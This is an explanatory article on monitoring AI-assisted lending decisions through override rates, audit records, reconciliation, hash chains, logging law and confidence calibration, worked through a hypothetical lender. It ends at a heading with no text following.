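# Monitoring AI decisions for bias, drift and process breakdown with audit records and override rates

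## What decision monitoring is and where override tracking came from

Decision monitoring is the regular study of an organisation's records of decisions involving an AI system, to check whether the system and the people who work with it still do what the organisation expects. Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use such systems to propose who should get a loan, an interview, a treatment or a benefit. Tests before launch cover only the cases the developers had at hand, so they cannot show what happens a year later, when the applicants have changed, a supplier has updated the model and the staff have grown used to agreeing with it. The deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system rather than the one that built it, has to learn that from its own records.

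### One application, from input to notice

A hypothetical lender receives 10,000 loan applications a month, including one from a woman who wants to borrow money for a car. Its AI system takes in her income, debts and payment history and recommends approval. The recommendation is what the system proposes before any person acts on the case. It comes with a confidence score of 0.80, the system's estimate of how likely the recommendation is to be right. These scores may not match the system's actual accuracy. How closely they match is called calibration, which is good if about 80 of every 100 recommendations scored 0.80 turn out to be right.

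The lender's rules send her file to one of its 12 reviewers. In human review, a person with the authority to change the outcome examines the case before the decision takes effect. The reviewer notices that her payslips come from a temporary contract with six weeks left, and declines the loan. This is the final decision, meaning the action taken in the case. It counts as an override because a reviewer made it and it differs from the recommendation. It is also an adverse decision because it denies her something she asked for.

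Suppose the lender's policy treats a refused loan as a high-risk decision, meaning one that law or an organisation's own policy recognises as having a serious effect on a person. The lender must then give the applicant a disclosure, which is a notice either that AI played a part or of the reasons for the decision and her right to contest it. The decision record is the stored account of the whole sequence: the inputs, the model version, the recommendation and its confidence score, the review, the final decision and the notices.

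Over a month, 7,000 applications go through with no human review and 3,000 go to the reviewers, about 250 per reviewer. The reviewers override 240 recommendations. The override rate is the share of reviewed recommendations that were overridden, which is 240/3,000, or 8%. Dividing by all 10,000 applications would give a lower figure, 2.4%, because it would include 7,000 cases that nobody had the chance to override.

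| Route | Recommendation | Applications | Finally approved | Finally declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | Approve | 5,048 | 5,048 | 0 |
| No human review | Decline | 1,952 | 0 | 1,952 |
| Human review | Approve | 2,000 | 1,856 | 144 |
| Human review | Decline | 1,000 | 96 | 904 |
| All | | 10,000 | 7,000 | 3,000 |

The lender declines 3,000 people a month, and only 1,048 of those declines follow human review. No reviewer opened the applications of the other 1,952 people, almost two thirds of the total, so the 8% override rate provides no direct information about them.

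### What each signal is meant to reveal

For those 1,952 people, and for the 5,048 whom the system approves alone, the lender should look for confident decisions that nobody reviewed. Organisations often let a case through without review because it has a high score. If the scores are poorly calibrated, the lender will make errors in the cases that no one checks.

A missing disclosure points to a different failure, process breakdown, in which staff or software skip a required step such as review, notice or logging, complete it late, or do it only as a formality. This harms the applicant, who can hardly contest a decision if she never received the reasons for it. The lender also learns of fewer mistakes, because it finds some of them through complaints, and people who get no notice complain less.

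Override rates are harder to interpret because the same change can have different causes. A jump from 8% to 15% could mean that the system's recommendations have got worse, or that a new head of credit has told reviewers to be strict. A fall to 1% could mean that the system is excellent, or that reviewers have slipped into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny.

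An override rate is more informative when broken down. The lender's reviewers reverse 7.2% of recommended approvals (144 of 2,000) and 9.6% of recommended declines (96 of 1,000), so they are somewhat more likely to correct the system for harshness than for leniency. Splitting overrides by applicant group can reveal bias, a systematic difference in treatment or error between groups that relevant differences between the cases do not explain. Splitting them by month can reveal drift, a change over time in the cases, in the system's behaviour, or in the relation between its outputs and the truth. Splitting them by reviewer may show that one of the 12 reviewers has not overridden anything since spring.

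### Overrides in bank supervision

Override tracking predates current AI by decades. Lenders had used credit scores, statistical formulas that rank applicants by how likely they are to repay, since around the mid-twentieth century, and loan officers had always been able to override them. In May 1997 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, wrote to bank chief executives about these overrides. *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) instructed management to validate its models regularly and to review tracking reports, "including the performance of overrides". For a lender, performance mainly means whether borrowers whom staff approved against the score repaid.

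The same bulletin lists bad practices that examiners had found in the preceding months, including "excessive overrides" as an example of inconsistent use of a model. Much of the rest of the list would be familiar to anyone monitoring an AI system now: staff not trained to follow a model's performance, information systems too poor to track it, scores applied to products or regions they weren't developed for, and input characteristics that might discriminate. Announcing the bulletin, the OCC (1997) warned that excessive overrides "can undermine the integrity of a credit scoring model". American Banker's *OCC Bulletin Cautions Bankers About Applying Credit Scoring Models* quotes the Comptroller, Eugene Ludwig, as saying that such models "can be used well or badly".

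Supervisors elsewhere adopted similar rules. In *Overrides* (2006), which is no longer in force, the Saudi central bank (SAMA) asked banks to identify overrides, track their performance separately and name the staff responsible for approving them. It also asked banks to monitor cases in which someone had excluded a variable or altered an input, which is useful because an override count can miss them. If a reviewer at the invented lender edits an applicant's income until the system changes its recommendation, they have bypassed the system as much as a reviewer who reverses a recommendation, but the count doesn't include the case because the final decision matches the recommendation.

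The fullest statement came in April 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance on model risk, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The guidance (OCC, 2011) divides model validation into three parts: evaluation of conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring, and analysis of outcomes. It includes overrides in ongoing monitoring. The agencies assumed that users of virtually any model will sometimes ignore, alter or reverse its output based on their own judgement, and they treated each override as a sign that the model "is not performing as intended or has limitations". Banks were to evaluate the reasons for overrides and analyse how the overridden cases performed. The passage on overrides gives no figure for a high rate, but says that a high rate, or an override process that consistently improves on the model, is often a sign that the model needs revision or redevelopment.

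The 1997 bulletin treats excessive overrides as a fault in how the bank uses its model, whereas the 2011 guidance treats them as evidence about the model. Either interpretation can still be right, and the override rate alone can't show which. The invented lender's reviewers approve 96 applicants a month whom the system would have declined. The system may be counting a certain kind of debt twice, which the reviewers have learned to spot, or two of the reviewers may be generous to applicants from their home town. The rate is 9.6% in either case. The stated reason for each override and the later repayment record of the 96 loans could distinguish the two explanations, and examining them is the further work called for in the 2011 guidance.

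However, this passage of the guidance warns only about experts who overrule a model too often, not about those who do so too rarely. That may have been a sensible priority for a bank in 2011, with experienced credit officers and a fairly simple score. It is less sensible where a reviewer has to get through a long queue of recommendations each day and agreeing is the quickest way to finish.

### The 2026 replacement

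On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance with a new text, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), attributed the revision to fifteen years of supervisory experience and industry feedback, and to advances in modelling. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded the agency's 1997 credit scoring bulletin on the same day, so both of the American texts described above lapsed.

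The new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, does not mention overrides. It keeps the comparison of model outputs with real outcomes, as well as ongoing monitoring, which checks whether a model performs as expected as products, clients and markets change. It also describes feedback from the people who use a model as valuable. The agencies gave no reason for leaving overrides out. They probably dropped them along with many other details when they replaced a fairly detailed list of things banks should do with a shorter statement of principles. It would be a stretch to read the omission as a finding that overrides do not matter.

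The force of the text has changed as well. It sets no enforceable standards, and a bank that departs from it will not draw supervisory criticism for that alone, although the agencies can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks in several steps on its own, because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank must use its own risk management to work out suitable controls for these systems. The principles therefore apply to a conventional statistical score at the invented lender, but not to a language model that reads payslips and drafts the recommendation. The OCC announced that the agencies planned to ask for information on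 banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

### The NIST playbook

Advice to count overrides also appears in guidance for a much wider audience. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body, released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for organisations in any sector. An accompanying playbook suggests actions that organisations are free to use or ignore. Under Measure 2.8, on transparency and accountability, NIST advises organisations to document how much oversight particular people exercise over a system's output and to "maintain statistics about downstream actions by end users and operators such as system overrides". It also advises them to keep figures on complaints, response times and how disputes were settled, along with audit logs that people can later use to look for the source of an error or bias.

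*Framing the Risk Management Framework* (Winters and Fergusson, 2023), a guide published by the privacy group EPIC, lists the playbook's actions by number. Measure 4.2 includes similar advice to measure how often override decisions occur and use the results to make improvements.

NIST lists SR 11-7, the bank supervisors' guidance, among its references for Measure 2.8, which shows the link to banking. But NIST mostly borrowed the counting. It suggests collecting statistics and leaves organisations to work out what a high or low number means, whereas the bank supervisors had offered an interpretation. That interpretation has had no official standing in the United States since April 2026, but the playbook still cites the document that contained it. This may change, since the framework is under revision and the playbook will be updated to follow, according to a notice in the playbook's *Manage*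 section.

### The state of practice in 2026

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST report AI 800-4, describes what practitioners find difficult about monitoring. The team began with 23 papers and a draft set of categories. In April and May 2025 they held three online workshops, one with 33 federal experts, one with 26 experts from universities, industry and civil society, and one with 157 participants, who criticised the draft. The reading list grew to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop remarks by theme. The report is good evidence of what informed people worry about, but it does not measure how many organisations monitor their systems or compare monitoring methods. It also emphasises generative AI, which the new banking guidance excludes.

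The paper divides monitoring into six categories, three of which cover most of what the hypothetical lender needs to watch. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, including whether it drifts or makes confident errors. Human factors monitoring covers how people and the system interact. Compliance monitoring checks adherence to laws and rules, including whether disclosures are missing. The other three categories are operational monitoring (whether the service runs consistently), security monitoring (attacks and misuse) and monitoring of large-scale impacts on society. Overrides fall under both functionality and human factors, because each one records a disagreement between a person and the system, and either may be wrong.

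Rao and colleagues found a lack of trusted guidelines or standards for methods and tools across all six categories. One participant complained that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Others wanted agreed baselines, with thresholds for deviation that would trigger a review, or did not know what should happen after someone found an anomaly. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues think may mean that research has neglected the subject. Their lists of gaps and barriers do not include override rates, even though the advice to track them is nearly thirty years old.

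Some of the difficulties the participants list apply directly to the lender. Logs are spread across separate systems, so the recommendation, review and notice for one decision may be in three places. Participants also raised Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it as a means of control. If a lender told its reviewers to keep overrides near 8%, the rate would soon be near 8%, however good or bad the recommendations were. Participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are plentiful, which is a risk with override counts because they are so plentiful.

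The hardest barrier to remove is the shortage of ground truth, meaning reliable knowledge of what the right answer was. This knowledge is often late or expensive to obtain, and sometimes it never arrives. The lender can wait a year or two and see which of its borrowers default, but it won't learn from its own loan book whether the 3,000 people it declined last month would have repaid.

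## What the audit record must contain

The lender can calculate an override rate, or find a declined applicant who never got her notice, only if its software stored the right facts at the time. Most of these facts are easy to record immediately but hard to recover a year later.

### One complete record

The table gives the record for the woman whose car loan a reviewer declined against the system's recommendation.

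| Field | Entry | What the lender can check with it later |
|---|---|---|
| Application and decision numbers | A-20417, decision 1 | Which entries belong to her case, and whether the lender decided it more than once |
| Time of recommendation | 3 November 2026, 09:14:07 UTC | Whether results changed after a particular date |
| Inputs | Pointer to a stored copy of her application | Which data the system used |
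| Versions | Model 4.2, lending policy 2026-09 | Whether a shift followed a new model or a new rule |
| Recommendation | Approve | How often reviewers disagree with the system |
| Confidence score | 0.80 | Whether scores are calibrated, and which confident decisions had no review |
| Review required | Yes, under routing rule 3 | Whether staff or software skipped a required review |
| Review status | Completed | Which cases belong in the override rate |
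| Reviewer | R07 | Whether one reviewer differs from the other 11 |
| File opened, recommendation shown | 10:02:10, 10:05:41 | Whether the reviewer read the file before seeing the recommendation |
| Active review time | 6 min 50 s | Whether the reviewer had time to examine the case |
| Final decision | Decline, 10:09:25 | What happened to the application |
| Reason code and note | "Income may not continue"; "Temporary contract ends in six weeks" | Why reviewers disagree with the system |
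| Risk class | High-risk (loan refused) | Which decisions require a notice |
| Notice | Reasons and right to contest, sent 4 November, 08:30 | Whether the notice went out, and when |

The input pointer should lead to a frozen copy of the application. If it leads to the applicant's live customer file and she finds a permanent job in December, anyone who later checks the November decision will see a steady income and think the reviewer made a mistake.

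A supplier often determines which version of the model a lender is using. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires developers to tell deployers about material updates "within a reasonable time", which could be after the update has started to affect decisions. The lender should therefore have the system attach its version number to every recommendation.

The software must set the risk class after the final decision. Under the lender's policy a refused loan is high-risk, but the system had recommended approving this one. If the software based the class on the recommendation, it would misclassify the 144 applicants a month whom reviewers decline against the system's advice, and a search for missing notices would find none of them.

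### Recording recommendations and reviews

The system's recommendation and the final decision need separate fields, and the decision must never overwrite the recommendation. Suppose the lender kept a single field called "outcome". The system recommended 7,048 approvals in the month, and the lender ended up with 7,000. Reviewers declined 144 applicants the system had recommended approving and approved 96 it had recommended declining, so they changed 240 decisions, but the totals would differ by only 48. With two fields, software can identify every override by comparing them, so the count doesn't depend on reviewers remembering to record each one.

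The audit record also needs an entry each time a reviewer agrees with the recommendation. If the review screen saves an entry only when a reviewer changes the recommendation, the lender will have 240 overrides but won't know whether they came from 3,000 reviews or 300.

Blank fields cause a similar problem, because an empty reviewer field could mean that nobody reviewed the case or that somebody did and the software lost the entry. Suppose it loses 300 of the 2,760 entries in which reviewers agreed with the system. An analyst who treats the blanks as unreviewed cases will calculate an override rate of 240/2,700, or 8.9%, and report 300 completed reviews as missing. The status field should have explicit values for "not required", "pending", "complete", "missed" and "unknown".

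Reviewers should choose their reason for an override from a short list of codes. With eight codes, 240 overrides a month average 30 per code, so a doubling in one of them is worth investigating. With 60 codes the average is four, and if all codes were equally likely, about three would reach eight or more in a typical month by chance. The codes are most useful if each points to a different repair, such as correcting bad data, giving the system an input it lacks, or changing a lending rule. The free-text note records details the code omits. If reviewers start choosing "other" more often, their notes should suggest which code to add.

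The software should write each entry when the event happens. A reviewer who records her reasons days later will probably give neater ones than she had at the time. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, proposes a standard format for decision records and warns that logging details after a decision avoids slowing it down but leaves gaps when the logging process fails or falls behind.

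### Checking that no record is missing

To find missing records, the lender has to compare the log with a list from another system, such as the loan system that gives every application its number, because reading the log alone won't reveal them. Auditors call this reconciliation.

Suppose the loan system lists 10,000 decided applications for the month and the log holds 9,985 decision records. The totals differ by 15, but matching them by application number shows that 40 applications have no record and 25 have two. The lender should therefore match individual cases as well as totals, and then look at what the 40 have in common. A server probably failed if they all date from one Saturday evening, but the problem is more serious if they are all refusals by the same reviewer.

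The same check works at each stage. The 3,000 cases that the rules sent to reviewers should have 3,000 review entries, and the 3,000 refusals should match 3,000 items on the mailing company's dispatch list. Payments are a rougher check on the 7,000 approvals, since some people never take up the loan. It makes sense to run these checks daily, while staff still have a chance of recovering what the software lost.

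Reconciliation finds fewer missing records when the two lists are less independent. If the same program creates both the application number and the log entry, a crash can remove both. Reconciliation also can't find an applicant whom a branch employee turns away before typing anything, because she appears in neither list.

The lender should also decide in advance what happens when logging fails. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard on logging by AI systems, requires the technical documentation to cover this, including, for example, how the system reacts when the log's memory is full. A lender, unlike a hospital alarm system, can reasonably stop making automatic decisions until the log works again, because an applicant can usually wait an hour.

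### Exposing later changes

A log can be complete and still have altered entries. After a complaint, an employee might change the logged recommendation from "approve" to "decline" to hide an override. Append-only storage is meant to prevent this by letting software add entries but not edit or delete them. A correction becomes a new entry that refers to the old one. An administrator with enough access may still be able to bypass this restriction.

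A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash is a short string calculated from a piece of data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different string. The software calculates each record's hash from the record's contents together with the hash of the record before it:

hash of record 501 = H(contents of record 501, hash of record 500)

If someone edits record 500, its recalculated hash no longer matches the one used in record 501. To hide the edit, they would have to recalculate the hashes of record 501 and every record after it.

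A person who controls the whole log can rewrite the entire chain of hashes, and for 10,000 records this takes a computer very little time. The lender should therefore send the latest hash to an outside party, such as its auditor, every day. A rewritten chain will not match the hash the auditor already holds. The auditor's copy also exposes the deletion of the newest records it covers, since the shortened chain would otherwise look intact.

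A hash chain preserves an entry whether or not it is true. It also can't reveal an event that nobody logged, because records 500 and 501 fit together whether or not the lender made another decision between them. Only reconciliation can find the missing event. Solozobov's review includes a well-known secure log design from 1999, by Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey, which protects entries made before a break-in from undetected alteration but can't stop the intruder from deleting entries or adding false ones afterwards.

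Some facts arrive after the chain has sealed the record. The notice in the example went out the next day, and the lender may wait two years to learn whether a borrower repaid. Each of these facts needs its own entry, linked to the original record by the decision number.

### The Decision Event Schema

Solozobov starts from the "Fragmented Trace Problem". The software that runs a model logs its predictions, a rules engine logs the rules it applied, and monitoring tools log the health of the servers. Nothing requires these logs to share a decision number, so someone investigating a refused loan may have to match their entries by time and guesswork. Governance frameworks specify what an organisation should record but give no data format for it.

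The proposed remedy, the Decision Event Schema, is a template for one machine-readable record per decision. It has six groups of fields:

- **Decision context** covers the inputs, their sources and their versions.
- **Decision logic** holds the rules or the model, its prediction and its confidence, and the final output.
- **Decision boundary** lists the other systems that contributed and what happens if one fails.
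- **Quality indicators** include the date of the last calibration and the risk level.
- **The human override record** gives the original output, the new one, who changed it and why.
- **Temporal metadata** contains the time, a sequence number, the hashes and the retention period.

Every decision record must contain ten fields: the schema version, the decision's identifier and type, the kind of logic used, the output, whether an override occurred, the time, the sequence number, the hash chain and the level of detail. If a person overrides an automated decision, the record fails validation unless it also includes both outputs, the time, the person's pseudonym or role, and a reason. This rule stops anonymous and unexplained overrides from entering the log unnoticed.

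Solozobov allows three levels of detail, from a few hundred bytes for routine decisions to 5 to 20 kilobytes for high-stakes ones, because full records slow down very fast systems. One published hash chain handled about 130 records a second, and Solozobov estimates that it would handle only 3 to 13 full records a second. The invented lender decides an application every four minutes or so. Even at 20 kilobytes each, three years of its records would take up 7.2 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick, so the lender has no technical reason to record any decision in less than full detail. A system that screens thousands of card payments a second would need the less detailed levels.

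Nobody had tested the schema in operation when the paper appeared. Solozobov used published speeds for five tamper-evident methods to estimate how much the larger records would slow them, and describes the results as extrapolations that still need a benchmark. Solozobov also compares the schema with existing formats, counting more than 25, and finds that only the schema covers all the layers. This is limited evidence of the schema's quality, because a format designed to fill the gaps in others will do well when judged against a list of those gaps.

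The schema requires a yes or no for whether an override occurred but has no field for whether a review took place. At the lender, "no" would cover both the 7,000 applications that nobody reviewed and the 2,760 in which a reviewer agreed with the system. The override rate can't be calculated from that field because the denominator, the number of reviews, is missing. The lender could solve this by logging each review as a separate human decision linked to the system's recommendation, or by adding a field, which the schema permits. It would also have to add a field for the applicant's notice.

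Solozobov acknowledges other limits. The override fields show that a person intervened, but not whether that person had the time and information to judge the case. For a machine-learning model, the record includes the input and output but not the reasoning between them. Staff can also come to fill in these fields as a formality.

### Records for AI agents

The schema does not cover generative AI with open-ended outputs or agents that learn continuously. Yet an AI agent might handle a loan application by reading the payslips, querying a credit bureau, calculating what the applicant can afford, emailing her for a missing document and drafting a recommendation. Any of these steps can go wrong. If the agent mistakes a monthly salary for a weekly one, a record containing only the final "approve" does not show the error.

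Each step therefore needs its own entry, with the application number, a step number and the numbers of the earlier steps whose results it used. An investigator can then work back from the recommendation to the misread payslip. Solozobov describes a military system that links data in this way, but it can trace a result from end to end only if every algorithm sends its messages through one shared channel. A credit bureau is unlikely to join the lender's channel, but the lender can still log the request it sent and the answer it received, with the bureau's reference number.

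An agent also acts, so the log should include what it had permission to do. Solozobov reviews Faramesh, an agent control system that checks each proposed action before it runs and then permits it, refuses it or holds it for human approval. The log entry contains the action, the version of the policy that applied and the result of the check. It leaves out the agent's reasoning, and Faramesh can't establish whether a permitted action was sensible. The lender might keep the agent's written explanations for investigators, but it should record the agent's actions separately.

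Overrides are harder to count when the agent can revise its recommendation during review. Suppose a reviewer corrects the salary, the agent changes its recommendation from "approve" to "decline", and the reviewer accepts. The final decision now matches the latest recommendation, so a simple comparison finds no override. The lender should keep the first recommendation and log the correction as a separate event. It should also keep calculating the override rate per reviewed application. If each case took 12 steps and the lender divided by steps, its 8% override rate would fall to 0.7% even if reviewers behaved the same way.

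ISO/IEC's draft lists handoffs between AI systems among the events to log. It requires the logging system to make related entries traceable to one another where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. When several companies run parts of the process, they could cite the last condition to justify leaving many related entries unlinked.

### The legal minimum

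Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)". The logs must help identify risky situations and support monitoring by the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer. The Act does not list the fields a loan system must log, but it is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. According to VDE, the German electrical engineering association, those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

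Solozobov treats Article 12 as requiring tamper-resistant logs, but the wording the paper quotes does not require them. A hash chain is good practice and may help a lender convince a regulator that its records are genuine.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Six months is too short for the lender's own needs, because the lender would delete the recommendations before it knew which borrowers had defaulted.

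None of these three duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, did not change their wording but postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include assessing a person's creditworthiness. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. A system already in use on the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private lender that launches its system in November 2027 and makes no significant design changes could therefore run it for years without these duties.

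Colorado's bill sets a longer period. For at least three years after a consequential decision, which includes lending decisions, a deployer must keep the records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance. The bill lists version identifiers and change logs as examples and does not mention overrides. A declined applicant can ask which system and version the lender used and where its data came from, so the lender needs to be able to look these up for each case.

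Technical standards may eventually settle more of the detail. In the ISO/IEC draft, a log entry typically has a time, a source, an event type (such as a user override), the data itself and a severity level. Organisations choose which events to log according to risk, and must justify the choice. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the draft had reached its final stage before publication by June 2026. A European companion standard, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment on 28 May. Neither was final in June. The European text matters more to the lender because it is meant to give organisations that follow it a presumption of conformity with the Act.

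### Personal data and group data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need and, in many cases, to erase it on request. These requirements limit what a log can keep, while its designers are tempted to keep everything because almost any detail might help a future investigation.

Solozobov recommends storing hashes of personal inputs by default. An auditor can then confirm that an application has not changed, but if the lender erases the original, the auditor can no longer read what it contained. Some hashed inputs can also be recovered by guessing. A living person has only about 40,000 possible birth dates, and a computer can hash them all in under a second and find the match. For inputs that an auditor may need to read, Solozobov's other suggestion, encrypting each applicant's data with a separate key, is better. The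 lender can then effectively erase one person's data by destroying that person's key, and the hash chain stays intact because the encrypted text hasn't changed.

The hardest choice is how to handle group data. The lender can't tell whether its reviewers decline one ethnic group more often than another unless it holds, or estimates, each applicant's ethnicity, but reviewers and the model should not use this information. It is sensible to keep it in a separate store, linked to the decision records by a code, and to give access only to the analysts who test for bias.

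Since July 2026, Article 4a of the EU AI Act has allowed deployers to process special categories of data, such as ethnic origin or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The lender must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties and document why it needed them. Age and sex are not special categories, so the lender can test for bias on those under the ordinary data protection rules. Article 4a does not require the lender to look for bias, and a cautious legal department could decide that it is safest to collect nothing. The lender would then be unable to find out whether it discriminates.

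The lender must also delete the special-category data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. That makes it hard to check a year later whether the correction lasted. The lender can keep monthly totals for each group if the groups are large enough that nobody can pick out an individual, but it must choose which totals to keep before deleting the data.

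## Finding confident decisions that nobody reviewed

For the 7,000 applications a month that no reviewer opens, the lender has a recommendation, a confidence score and a final decision, but no second opinion. A simple rule over the decision records picks out the cases that most need one:

*Flag a decision if its confidence score is at least 0.95, no reviewer had finished examining the case when the decision took effect, and the case belongs to a risk class on the lender's list.*

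A review completed the day after a refusal letter went out could not have changed the outcome. A case whose review status is "pending", "missed" or "unknown" therefore counts as unreviewed once the decision has taken effect.

In one month, 5,000 of the 7,000 unreviewed decisions have a score of 0.95 or more. The lender's list covers all its loan decisions, so the rule flags all 5,000. Of these, 120 are for loans secured on the applicant's home, which the lender's written policy always requires a person to review.

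### Missed reviews and unchecked automation

The 120 home-secured loans should have been reviewed, and someone should find out at once why they weren't. Suppose the lender launched a new home-improvement loan in October and nobody added its product code to the routing rules. The software would have entered "not required" in the review status field for all 120. An analyst who compared required reviews with completed ones would count 3,000 of each and see no problem. The flag will catch this fault only if it is calculated from the loan type and the written policy instead of the review status field.

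A search for missed reviews should also cover decisions at every confidence score. A home-secured loan with a score of 0.70 needs a review as much as one with a score of 0.97, and the 2,000 unreviewed decisions with lower scores may include more of these loans.

The other 4,880 flagged decisions broke no rule. The lender chose to automate them, and the flag shows how many decisions it has automated without checking. The lender needs to know how often the system gets these decisions wrong, and it can't learn that by looking for breaches of procedure.

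The two searches suit different staff. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties, from systemic oversight, which examines many cases together to retrain or redesign a system. The compliance officer should get the missed reviews, preferably every day, while there is still time to hold back a letter or a payment. The team that looks after the model should get the rest.

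### What calibration measures

If the scores were well calibrated, about 97% of recommendations scored 0.97 would be right, which would be a good reason to skip review. What counts as "right" depends on what the score estimates. Some credit systems estimate the chance that a borrower will repay. The invented lender's system estimates the chance that its recommendation follows the written lending policy, and an expert can check that without waiting two years to see whether the borrower defaults.

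The usual summary figure is expected calibration error. An analyst sorts checked recommendations into bands by confidence, finds the gap between mean confidence and the share that were right in each band, and averages the gaps, giving larger bands more weight:

expected calibration error = Σ (cases in band ÷ all cases) × |share right − mean confidence|

Suppose the lender checked 1,000 recommendations before launch.

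| Confidence band | Cases | Mean confidence | Share right | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and above | 500 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 0.80 to 0.94 | 300 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| Below 0.80 | 200 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| All | 1,000 | | | | 0.016 |

An error of 0.016 is low, but it describes the applications the lender had before launch, and those can change. Suppose the lender starts taking applications through car dealers, and 1,000 of its 5,000 confident decisions now concern self-employed people, who were rare in the system's training data. The system still gets about 97% of the other 4,000 decisions right, making 120 errors, but it gets only about 72% of the decisions on self-employed people right, making 280 errors. The error rate among confident decisions has risen from 3% to 8%. The scores look the same as before, with a mean of 0.97, because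 the system scores the new applicants as if they were like the old ones.

Even recalculating the expected calibration error might not raise an alarm. If 92% of decisions in the top band were right and nothing changed elsewhere, it would be 0.041, below the limit of 0.05 used in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of a credit-risk system. Yet errors in the top band, which nobody reviews, would have nearly tripled. The lender should check that band separately.

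The system in that study exceeded its own limit, with an error of 0.117 on 500 cases. Its scores were consistently overconfident in the low-risk range, where most applications fell. The developers had used a training method that ranks the rare bad loans better but distorts the probabilities. The system used those probabilities to assign the "high", "moderate" or "low" risk label that the loan officer saw, so a reviewer who relies on such a label repeats the error.

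The choice of bands also affects the result. A band might contain 100 recommendations scored 0.91, of which 97 are right, and 100 scored 0.99, of which 93 are right. Mean confidence and the share right are both 0.95, so the gap is zero even though the recommendations with higher scores were right less often. Some researchers prefer the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It needs no bands, but it also improves with accuracy, so a good score doesn't by itself establish good calibration.

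### How well language models' confidence matches their accuracy

A conventional credit score comes from a formula fitted to past outcomes, whereas a language model's confidence figure is usually generated as text, like the rest of its answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that these figures match accuracy poorly because the model has learned how people express confidence rather than how often it is right.

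The evidence closest to the lender's situation comes from medicine. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system had to find the evidence, apply a clinical standard and state its confidence. In the half of cases where each system was most confident, it answered between 74.5% and 83.7% correctly, so even the best system got about one in six of these cases wrong.

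Confidence also varied much less than accuracy between types of answer. The systems were right 85.6% of the time when they answered "yes", with a mean confidence of 0.894, but only 33.6% of the time when they judged a case medically ambiguous, with a mean confidence of 0.797. Google's Gemini models gave 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases, so a deployer can't use the confidence scores to pick out the doubtful ones among them.

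*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also found large differences between models. On 200 multiple-choice questions, expected calibration error ranged from 0.067 to 0.344 across 15 models, compared with 0.053 for the one human volunteer. The most accurate model did not have the lowest calibration error, and the worst calibrated was among Google's more recent releases. Many of the questions were deliberately odd (one asked for the fifth word of a chapter in a novel), so the figures won't carry over to loans. The lender still has reason to measure calibration again after an upgrade, even if the new model is more accurate.

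The most extreme gap between confidence and results comes from a test on open geometry problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose problems that it had at least an even chance of solving. Across the 87 valid problems, it forecast an average 61.7% chance of success but solved nine, or 10.3%. Forecasting success on an unsolved conjecture is much harder than rating a finished loan recommendation, so the lender should expect a smaller gap.

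Part of the overconfidence comes from training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six openly available models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but expected calibration error by 13.1. The models' confidence was also up to 26% higher for their own answers than for identical answers that appeared to come from a user. Presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence figure reduced the overconfidence without retraining.

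The lender could try this, but it would then have to choose its 0.95 threshold again. *Ordinal Gates, Cardinal Bets* (2026), on language models in finance, warns that replacing the model or changing how one asks for its confidence can silently invalidate a control fitted to the old scores. If a new version tends to give 0.96 where the old one gave 0.93, thousands of applications could skip review with no change in policy.

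### Why routing by confidence leaves errors unseen

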